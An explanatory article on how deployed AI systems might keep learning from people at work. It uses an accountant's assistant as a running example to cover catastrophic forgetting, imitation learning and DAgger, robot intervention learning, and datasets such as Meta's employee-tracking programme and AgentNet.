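# Continual learning from watching people solve problems, and catastrophic forgetting in deployed AI systems

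## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning?

Continual learning means training a machine-learning system on new material over time while keeping the abilities it already had. People do this without much thought. A nurse who learns a new drug protocol, for example, does not forget how to take blood pressure. Neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, do it badly. Training one on something new can erase much of what it could do before. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, a name that dates back to experiments from 1989.

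The problem has become practical because AI systems are now used alongside skilled workers. For example, an assistant might run on an accountant's computer while she closes the monthly books. According to the accounting firm Gross Mendelsohn, this means making sure that a company's internal records agree with outside facts such as bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its vendors. Small errors can compound over time. The accountant matches payments to invoices, investigates an unexplained bank charge, and knows that one supplier always bills late. An assistant that watched her in January might do some of this work in February and most of it by June. To do so, it must retain some of what it learned in January without losing anything else it needs.

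### Weights, training and freezing

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, its guesses are close to random. Over millions of sentences, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights so that likely next words get higher probabilities. Everything the model learns this way, whether French or bookkeeping, is stored as small changes to the same shared set of weights.

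Developers train AI models in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on much less material, which they choose to make it useful for particular purposes.

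Then the developer usually freezes the weights and releases the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees customers that each model ID stands for one fixed set of weights and that updated versions ship under new IDs. The surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers, can still change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. But the weights stay the same even if the accountant complains to the assistant every day.

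Organisations have good reasons to freeze a deployed model's weights. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), each update requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and it risks catastrophic forgetting. So a deployed system normally improves only when the developer releases a new model.

### Policies, and how far they move

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or output in a situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the text so far and the outputs are the possible continuations. For the accountant's assistant, the situation might be a ledger on the screen, and the outputs might be clicks and entries. The trained model is the policy, and training it further changes those probabilities.

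Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, writes the SFT objective as the average of −log P(y|x), where x is an input, y is the output the trainer wants, and P(y|x) is the probability the model currently gives to y. Training lowers this average. An output to which the model already gives probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one to which it gives 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, so training pushes the model to change most on the examples it was least likely to produce. When the examples record what a person did in each situation, SFT is also called behavioural cloning.

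Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether the two sides of a ledger balance.

Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the model itself has just produced. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, states the condition that the model being trained must be the same model that generated the data. Composer is the AI model built into Cursor's code editor. A recording of the accountant fails the condition because she produced it, and it may contain moves the model would almost never make.

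To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Suppose the assistant meets the unexplained bank charge and has only two possible outputs: ask the accountant, or post the charge to miscellaneous expenses. Before training it gives each a probability of 0.5. After training it asks with probability 0.9 and posts with probability 0.1. For each output, take the new probability times the natural logarithm of new over old, and add up:

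0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The divergence is measured in nats. An unchanged policy would score zero, and a small shift to 0.6 and 0.4 would score only 0.02. The measure is not symmetric. Swapping the old and new policies in the earlier example gives 0.51, so researchers have to state which direction they use. For a real model, they average the divergence over many situations. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* summarises a result by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the original policy, measured on the new task, predicts well how much the model forgets.

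### Three places to keep something new

Suppose the accountant shows the assistant that the late-billing supplier needs an estimated entry in December, although its invoice will not arrive until January. The system could store this in its weights, in an adapter, or in text outside the model.

If a developer trains it into the weights, the model can use it without looking anything up, and may extend it to other suppliers who bill late. But the developer then has less control over it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that once an experience has spread across the weights, it is hard to say how far its influence reaches, and harder still to trace it, set an expiry date on it or delete it. Training can also damage the model's other skills. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026) describes a team that fine-tunes a deployed model to improve its mathematics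 and ends up with a model slightly worse at creative writing, code and a dozen other things. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound, because every skill depends on the same weights and the update changed them.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original model stays frozen. The common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). One layer of a model might hold a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to that matrix as the product of two smaller ones, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent of the original. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

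That last property depends on keeping the adapter separate from the model, which the term "LoRA" does not always imply. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two ways of using LoRA over a series of tasks. One trains a single adapter on each task in turn. The other trains a new adapter for each task and merges it into the model before the next task begins. Merging changes the original weights each time, so they are no longer protected. The single adapter leaves the original weights alone, but later tasks can overwrite earlier ones within the adapter because its small set of weights must hold them all. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids both problems, but the system must then pick the right adapter for each job.

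Text outside the model is the simplest of the three. The assistant writes a note ("estimate this supplier's December bill") and stores it in a file, and the software adds the note to the model's input when it seems relevant. The note changes the model's behavior without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a memory feature of this type. It keeps a list of short files that the user can read, correct or delete, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

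### Stability and plasticity

A system that keeps learning needs both plasticity, the capacity to learn new things, and stability, the capacity to retain what it has learned. The conflict between them has been known as the stability–plasticity dilemma since Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s. In a 1999 passage quoted in slides from ICML, a machine-learning conference, the psychologist Robert French wrote that a system should be "simultaneously sensitive to, but not radically disrupted by, new input". A frozen model is perfectly stable but learns nothing. If someone fine-tunes it freely on each month's books, it becomes plastic, but by summer it may have lost skills that nobody thought to test.

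Chen and colleagues define continual learning as finding the weights that give the lowest total error over a sequence of tasks, 1 to T, each with its own data. If all the data were available at once, this would be ordinary training. In continual learning the tasks arrive one at a time, and the old data is often unavailable because of storage, privacy or computing constraints. Training then minimizes only the error on the newest task. A model training on January invoices can therefore get worse at French without any increase in the error being minimized. Replay mixes old or self-generated examples into the new training, which brings the error on some earlier tasks back into the total.

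Storing new knowledge outside the weights changes the dilemma but doesn't remove it. As a store of notes grows, an old note can fall so far in the search ranking that it no longer reaches the model, even though it still exists. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. Networks can also suffer from loss of plasticity, which is distinct from forgetting. After very long training, some become worse at learning anything new.

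### What the accountant gives off

People at work produce several kinds of signal that a system could learn from, and they differ a good deal in what they contain.

A full demonstration gives the system the most to learn from: the accountant closes the books while the system records each situation and what she did in it. Two commercial products already work from recordings like this. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains how a user can record the screen, clicks, typing and voice for about ten minutes, after which the Claude model drafts a written "skill" for the user to approve. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* turns a demonstrated workflow into a similar document, which its Codex agent reads as context for later tasks. Both products store the lesson as text. Demonstrations leave out most of the reasons for the actions they contain. Anthropic advises users to talk while they record,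 because the screen alone does not show why someone skips a step.

When the assistant tries and fails, the accountant can correct it by explaining that the payment belongs to the March invoice and showing how to post it. Tablan and colleagues compared this kind of correction with a bare verdict of right or wrong. Their agent attempted 97 simulated bank-customer tasks four times each, with frozen weights and a store of notes that carried over between attempts. With the model Mistral Large, notes written from the verdict alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When the agent also received the verified sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without memory. The researchers' company makes the memory system they tested. A more important limitation is that the same tasks came back unchanged, so a note about the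 solution fitted the next attempt exactly. An accountant's tasks vary from month to month, so the advantage of corrections could well be smaller there.

When an accountant changes the assistant's draft entry from 4,000 to 4,600 without explanation, the system has an exact record of the change but must infer whether she was correcting an error or expressing a preference. An unchanged draft is also ambiguous, since she may have approved it or never read it.

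Users' verbal reactions are the most plentiful signal but also the vaguest. From "No, you did it again", the system can learn that something went wrong, but it has to work out what. Cursor uses both edits and reactions. When Jackson and colleagues compared versions of its Composer model on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% with the new training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

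These differences determine which kind of training can use a signal. A demonstration or correction contains a right answer, so SFT can use it directly as an example. An edit provides a rejected draft and an accepted version, a pair that some preference training methods require. A reaction contains no answer and can only be turned into a score, which RL can use.

### Live learning and collecting for later

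"It learns from its users" can describe two arrangements. In live learning, the system changes because of what people do with it. In collection, the developer stores what people do and may use it to train a later model, while the deployed model stays the same. In 2024, the software developer Simon Willison explained that chatting with a model does not train it, but he had to add that many providers' terms let them use the chats to improve their models.

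OpenAI's consumer products are an example of collection. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. If the accountant's firm uses a business account, her months of corrections will not be used to train future OpenAI models unless the firm opts in.

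Cursor does something much closer to live learning. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the method to March 2026. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current Composer, convert the users' responses into scores, and compute new values for all the weights. They then test the result for regressions and deploy it if it passes. One cycle takes about five hours. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* states that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. This can be true only if "online" means an update after each interaction, which would exclude Cursor's method because it trains in large batches and tests before deploying. Whether AI systems need anything closer to the way a person learns on the job is still disputed.

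For the accountant, the arrangements differ in speed and in who benefits. A written skill can help her the same afternoon, but only she benefits unless she shares it. Under a scheme like Cursor's, her reactions could affect the model for every user within hours, but only as a tiny part of a very large batch. If her data is collected for a later release, she may have to wait for that release, and she can't tell whether anything she did went into it.

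## What can a machine learn by watching a person solve a problem?

From a recording, a machine can at least learn what the person did in each situation. This is useful, but a system that only copies actions tends to fail when its mistakes lead to situations the person never faced. Other methods involve getting the person's help in those situations, inferring actions that weren't recorded, or trying to infer the person's goal.

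### Behavioural cloning

To clone the accountant's behaviour, a developer first cuts her recording into pairs. Each pair holds a situation s (the ledger and bank statement on her screen) and the action a that she took next. The developer then applies SFT to the pairs, with her actions as the example outputs. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write the aim as maximising the average log-probability of the recorded actions, which is the same as minimising this loss:

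L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ is the policy, and N is the number of recorded pairs.

The loss doesn't measure the result of the work. If the accountant posted an entry to the wrong account, that pair counts as much as any other, and the model can reach a very low loss without any information about whether the books balance. The loss also treats the pairs as separate examples, although in real work each action changes the situation for the next one.

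### How small errors compound

If the cloned assistant matches a payment to the wrong invoice at step 12, the ledger then contains a discrepancy that appears in none of the accountant's recordings. The model has no examples of how to handle it, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything she showed.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much worse the clone can do than the expert. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Then the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT². One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from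 the number of later steps that one mistake can affect.

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step over T = 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, if errors are independent. If mistakes had no after-effects, the clone would get one step wrong on average. But the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 wrong steps, so it doesn't rule out a mistake at every step.

The worst case can happen. Suppose a policy always gets the first step wrong but copies the expert perfectly in the other 99 situations she showed. Its average error is 1%, but if that first mistake can't be repaired, all 100 steps may fail. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. At the same 1% error rate, the formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

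The bound on extra cost is lower if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε in the situations it produces has an extra cost of at most uεT. With the same numbers, this bound is u × 0.01 × 100 = u. If the accountant could undo a wrong match in three steps, u would be about 3. If the wrong action sent out money that the bank could not get back, u might be as high as 100, and this bound would be no better than the first.

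However, the better bound measures the error rate ε in the situations the assistant encounters, while the other measures it in those the accountant encounters. Recordings of the accountant can make ε low in her situations, but to use the better bound, a developer has to make it low in the assistant's.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) qualified the T² result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss above and treated each recorded run as a whole, instead of counting mistakes step by step. They assumed an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a single network that serves every step, and a class of models that includes one matching the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T, so doubling the length of the month-end close would double the recordings required, rather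 than quadruple them as in the older analysis. Without further assumptions, methods that keep consulting the expert cannot guarantee anything better. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, scaled for the length of the task, did not grow as the runs got longer.

The theoretical results are worse for continuous movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a 2025 paper on control systems, shows that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. Feedback between the system and an imperfect policy is enough to cause this. Exponential growth is the worst case, however, and Foster and colleagues' walker, which also moves continuously, did not show it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes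 errors as compounding less when actions are discrete. That is somewhat encouraging for office software, where most actions are clicks and keystrokes.

### DAgger: labelling the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to the accountant, it would work like this:

1. She closes a set of books, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
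2. The policy works on another set of books and makes its own mistakes.
3. She goes through the situations it reached and gives the action she would have taken in each.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

In early rounds the expert can also take some of the steps, because a poor policy spends much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach. Training on the whole collection is a form of replay, but the developer must store all the data and train on a growing dataset.

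Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so the recordings contained no example of standing right next to a wall. DAgger collected such examples as soon as its own player got stuck. The best DAgger player travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

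### Learning from video that shows no actions

Behavioral cloning requires a record of the person's actions as well as the situation, and most recordings of people at work don't include the actions. An online bookkeeping tutorial shows menus opening and figures appearing in cells, but has no log of clicks and keystrokes.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a player's action at each moment from a stretch of video. They used 1,962 hours of recordings of contractors playing the game Minecraft while software logged their keypresses and mouse movements. On recordings held back from training, the model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

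Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one, because the inverse dynamics model can use later frames. If a block breaks, the player must have been hitting it just before. A cloned policy has only earlier frames and must infer what the player intended. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone trained on the same recordings.

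They then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They filtered out unsuitable material, such as footage overlaid with logos or the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with inferred actions, and the researchers trained a policy on them by ordinary behavioural cloning.

The resulting policy could chop down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 actions. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. After further training to imitate a narrower set of recordings, it could make stone tools. Reinforcement learning, in which the policy practiced the skills it had learned by watching and was scored on the results, then enabled it to make diamond tools, which can take a proficient person more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

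Researchers have since applied the idea to ordinary computer work. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trains an inverse dynamics model on pairs of successive screens and the action between them, then uses it to turn web tutorials into sequences that an agent can execute. The model takes only pixels as input, so it does not need access to each program's internals. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model to find each click, drag, scroll and burst of typing in a screen recording, with its start and end time. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026), the agent itself first learns to infer the action between two screens and to predict the next screen from an action, then trains on full demonstrations. Predicting the next screen teaches it, for example, that clicking a certain field opens a drop-down list.

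All of these methods depend on actions having visible effects, but when the accountant copies a figure with a keyboard shortcut, the screen may not change. Inverse dynamics also recovers only her actions, not her goal.

### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (RL) is a way to try to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. It involves searching for a score, called a reward function, that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. This reverses ordinary RL, which starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Ross and colleagues mention inverse RL as a way to learn a cost function for a planner, citing 2004 work by Abbeel and Ng.

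A reward function R(s, a) gives a number to each action in each situation. In the simplest version, the method looks for an R under which the accountant's sequence of actions earns at least as much as any other sequence open to her:

Σ R(s, a) along her path ≥ Σ R(s, a) along any other path

The developer can then train a policy to maximise R, including in situations she never demonstrated. A clone that has only seen her match payments one at a time has little information about what to do when a customer pays nine invoices at once. If the assistant had inferred that the ledger should agree with the bank, it could look for a way to make them agree.

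Too many reward functions satisfy the inequality. Setting R to zero everywhere satisfies it because every path then earns the same, and doubling any solution gives another. A more serious problem is that very different goals can fit the same behaviour. Every December the accountant posts an estimate for the supplier who bills late. She may want to record each cost in the right year, avoid questions from the auditor, or simply repeat last year's entries. All three goals lead to the same entry as long as the supplier keeps billing late. In the first year that the invoice arrives on time, an assistant that inferred the third goal would still post an estimate and count the cost twice.

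Practical methods add a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward that scores her path above the alternatives by the widest margin. The rule is the designer's assumption and may be wrong. More recordings help only if they include cases where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. People also make mistakes, and the recording may not show whether a step that looks wasted was a slip or a check she considers important.

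### Robots that learn from interventions

The best evidence about machines that learn from people while doing a job comes from robotics. The original version of DAgger is awkward here because a person watching a robot arm fumble has to specify the correct movement for every moment, which is hard. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over the controls when it goes wrong, and hands them back afterwards. The robot learns from what the person does while in control.

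Liu and colleagues built a system of this kind called Sirius. It sorts recorded steps into demonstrations, human interventions, the 15 robot actions (about two seconds) before each intervention, and the robot's other actions. It then trains with the cloning loss, multiplying each step's loss by a weight. Interventions always make up half of the weighted total, so if they are 5% of the recorded steps, each one counts ten times. The 15 actions before an intervention get a weight of zero, on the reasoning that the person stepped in because the robot was going wrong.

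After three rounds, Sirius's success rate on two real tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods, was 27% higher than that of the best earlier methods. The researchers ran only 32 trials per method, with a single operator for each task. The operator had to watch the robot constantly but intervened less each round. A later system, *ARMADA* (2025), cut the share of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, although ARMADA started with a higher share.

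Corrections have limits as teaching material. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, point out in *π*0.6* that a takeover disrupts the robot's work, that even experts intervene inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. They therefore combined corrections with RL. A second network estimates how far each situation is from success. Actions that improve on this estimate by enough are labeled "positive", and the rest "negative", except that human corrections are always labeled "positive". The policy trains on all of these actions with the label as an extra input, and the researchers then run it with the label set to "positive".

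For a box-assembly task, each round used 600 runs by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but was double the starting rate after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes with about 90% success. On a shirt-folding task with a strict standard, two rounds of 600 runs without any corrections brought success to 97%. Amin and colleagues started each round of training from the original pretrained model, using all the task data so far, because this helped avoid drift over repeated updates.

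*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) extended these methods to a fleet of 16 robots, which worked on eight tasks for four hours and gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience. One shared policy learned from the robots' successes, failures and human interventions. On the four longest tasks, such as brewing tea and mixing cocktails, it scored 0.91 out of 1. A policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.68, and one trained with a form of human-gated DAgger scored 0.73.

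In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the separate contributions of demonstrations, corrections and practice. Across five tasks, demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%. Adding human corrections raised it to 81.0%. The robots then practised without further corrections. When a run failed, the system searched for similar moments in successful runs by any robot in the fleet and trained more heavily on those. This raised the success rate to 97.3%, 16.7 points higher than that of people operating the same robots by remote control. People still had to reset the scene and record whether each run had succeeded.

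Yu and colleagues found that, on the harder tasks, corrections collected on a single robot sometimes left the policy worse than it had been after demonstrations alone. They suggest that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. An assistant that learns only from one accountant could have the same problem.

Good corrections are also expensive. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots, one person by remote control and the other on the floor. Success rates reach 80% to 95% on four tasks, but training a skilled remote operator often takes weeks or months. Once a robot has learned to recover from errors, its recordings are full of errors followed by recoveries. Training on the unedited recordings would also teach it to repeat the errors, so a separate model cuts out the errors. Zhai and colleagues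 warn that training only on the newest recordings causes catastrophic forgetting, so they either mix in all the earlier data or reduce the size of the updates from unfamiliar examples. *SteerUMI* (2026) addresses the cost of running robots by having people collect corrective demonstrations with handheld devices.

### What watching leaves out

If the accountant skips an invoice without comment, she may have suspected fraud, been waiting for a call, or forgotten. A clone may learn to skip invoices that look similar on the screen, though her reason may have had little to do with how the invoice looked. People can explain their actions by talking while they record or by labeling their corrections. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person who corrects a robot also records what the correction meant and its type. The system groups corrections by type and derives a common objective from each group, so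 it learns more than the individual movements.

Recordings also omit the options that she considered and rejected. If she posts a bank charge to one account, cloning makes that account more probable and the others less probable. The loss does not distinguish an account that would have been illegal from one that would have done nearly as well. Interventions supply some of the missing information, because the robot's actions just before a takeover are an option that a person saw and rejected. Sirius discards those actions, while *OopsieRecover* keeps them as evidence of what was going wrong. Interventions provide evidence only about mistakes that the machine has made.

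The hardest gap to close is information the person had and the machine lacked. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. People at work often have a similar advantage. Suppose the supplier phones to say that its December bill will be 4,600, so the accountant changes the estimate from 4,000. In another month no one calls, and she leaves the estimate unchanged. On screen the two months look identical until she types. From a thousand months like these, a clone could learn how often she changes the figure but not when to change it. DAgger would not solve this, because her labels would depend on the same phone calls. Foster and colleagues' more favourable result would not apply either, because no policy that sees only the screen can match hers. The assistant would need a record of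 the call, or it would have to ask her.

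## Where do recordings of human work come from, and what do they contain?

The web holds much finished work but few logs of the clicks and keystrokes that produced it. To get such logs, a developer can record employees during their ordinary work or pay people to do tasks while software records them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried recording its employees on a large scale in 2026. The public dataset AgentNet came from people paid to do tasks.

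### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of the screen. The software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), would run on work-related apps and websites, according to internal memos cited in Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). According to one memo, Meta wanted to improve its models where they struggle to use a computer the way people do, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said that Meta would use the data only to train models, never to assess employees' performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content.

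Another memo, by chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct, review and help improve them. Bosworth wanted the agents to detect where people had felt the need to intervene. The robot systems described earlier learn from the same kind of signal.

MCI recorded employees as they worked, but no model learned live from what it recorded. Meta planned to use the recordings in its training pipeline, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*, so they could affect only models that Meta trained later.

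Many employees objected. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes messages in which they asked how Meta would avoid capturing users' personal information or employees' health and financial records, since the tool could run on Gmail. Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer, said the project had passed a privacy review, and told one employee that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce. Some employees feared that their recordings would help build their replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Bosworth's memo gave some grounds for this fear, although it did not link the recordings to the layoffs.

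Meta made concessions at the start of June. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) lists stronger privacy protections, exemptions that some staff could request, and a button to pause the recording for 30 minutes. By then more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, and later more than 1,800 had. The organisers responded to the concessions by saying Meta should scrap MCI entirely.

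Meta paused the programme three weeks later, on 22 June, for a different reason. On 18 June, an employee had found that people across the company could open data collected through MCI. Outlook Business reported that a first repair failed. According to the security notice, quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the data spanned 45,000 database tables and included full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and "people and performance data". The performance data does not show that Meta broke its promise about assessments, because a manager's screen would naturally contain such material. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

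Bosworth later gave a fuller account, reported in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said that a researcher had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place, and that nobody from outside had broken in. He also said that Meta had widened the opt-outs because it had been collecting too much similar data, and variety matters far more to a model than volume. The petition probably mattered too, since the concessions followed weeks of protest.

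The technical point is plausible in any case, because in Ross and colleagues' experiment, a program that learned a kart-racing game by imitation did not improve when trained on more laps that were nearly identical.

The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed, but had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a timeline published on 28 October, found no later change.

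### AgentNet, a public dataset

Meta's recordings are private, so outsiders cannot check what they contain or how much they would improve a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released much of a comparable dataset, AgentNet, and describe it in detail in *OpenCUA*. It has 22,625 tasks that people carried out on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, using more than 140 applications and 190 websites.

The researchers recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, and all of them signed consent forms. Each person installed a tool on their own computer that ran in the background and recorded a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons and fields that programs normally provide for screen readers. People could review and edit their recordings before submitting them with a written statement of the goal.

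To get a variety of tasks, the researchers had participants choose from a list of about 200 applications and websites, and encouraged long tasks that used professional features or several programs at once. They asked for tasks with more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. The average task has 18.6 steps.

A raw recording of one task can contain thousands of tiny signals. The researchers' software merged them into meaningful actions, so a run of key presses became a piece of text and a series of small scrolls became one scroll. It then paired each action with a picture of the screen just before it. For clicks, it used a picture from just before the mouse began to move, because in the last frame before a click the pointer is already on the right button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

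These pairs are suitable for behavioural cloning, but training on them directly worked poorly. After training on about 27,000 recordings, a model completed only 4.4% of tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer tasks with automatic checks.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model also needed the reasoning behind each action, and they had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write it. The process had three parts:

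1. A "reflector" compared the screens before and after each action and judged whether the step was correct and necessary. Training skipped the steps it rejected, but the explanation of the mistake remained available when the system wrote the reasoning for later steps.
2. A "generator" received the goal, the history, the screen and the action the person had actually taken. It wrote a description of what was on the screen and a line of thought leading to the action.
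3. A "summariser" rewrote vague goals more precisely and scored the whole recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it matched the goal.

Because of the first part, participants did not have to work perfectly. When someone opened the wrong menu and then closed it, the recording became an example of noticing and fixing an error.

With the reasoning and other changes to training, a model trained on a similar number of recordings reached 18.5%. More data helped even when it came from a different operating system. The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 5.0% for the general model it started from. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, scored 61.4% at the time.

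The recordings do not account for the whole rise from 5.0% to 45.0%. The largest model also trained on general text and images, on exercises in locating items on a screen, and on 8,000 runs by other AI systems. Some of the human recordings it used are not in the public dataset. Human recordings seem to have been useful once the researchers had added a great deal to them. In one version of the training, the researchers made general examples 30% of the mixture, a form of replay meant to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

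Claude wrote the added reasoning after seeing what the person did, so it is a plausible explanation of the action, not a record of the person's thoughts. The test scores do not show whether the explanation matches the person's actual reasons. If the accountant changes her estimate after the supplier's phone call, a generator that sees only her screen may attribute the change to a rise in last year's bills. A model trained on that explanation would learn a rule she never followed. This problem matters less for tasks like inserting a table into a slide, where the goal and the screen explain nearly every step.

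Later work has concentrated on combining scattered resources. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 benchmarks into a platform with more than 30,000 tasks whose results software can check, and converts stored demonstrations into the training formats of 14 model families. Automatic checks complement recordings, which show how a person does a task but not whether a model's own attempt succeeded.

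### What each kind of record reveals

Screen recordings are only one source of data on human work. The Next Web mentions that in January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload samples of real work, such as a finished report or spreadsheet. Developers can also collect people's edits to AI drafts, or pay contractors to explain their thinking as they work. A model could learn different things from each of these four sources.

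| Source | Does it show the steps? | Does it show the reasons? | Does it show whether the outcome was good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen recording | Yes, if they happen on the recorded computer | Rarely | Only if the result appears before the recording ends |
| Finished work product | No | Only those written in the document | Partly: someone thought it fit to use |
| Edit to AI output | Only the change from draft to final version | Rarely | Partly: someone preferred the new version |
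| Narrated work | Yes, if the screen is recorded too | Yes, as far as the person can put them into words | Only if someone checks the result |

An accountant's finished books may be the best evidence of what good work looks like, but they don't show that one bank charge took her an hour to explain. An AI system could still learn from them by attempting the same job and comparing its result with hers. Her edits to a draft are more specific because they show where she thought it fell short, though they leave out any errors she overlooked.

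Narration comes closest to supplying the missing reasons. But it is slow, and it may change the work, because a person who has to explain each step may choose a method that is easy to explain. Experts often recognise that a figure looks wrong before they can say why, so the reason they give may be one they worked out afterwards. Narration is still better evidence than Claude's reconstruction in AgentNet, because the accountant knows about the phone call.

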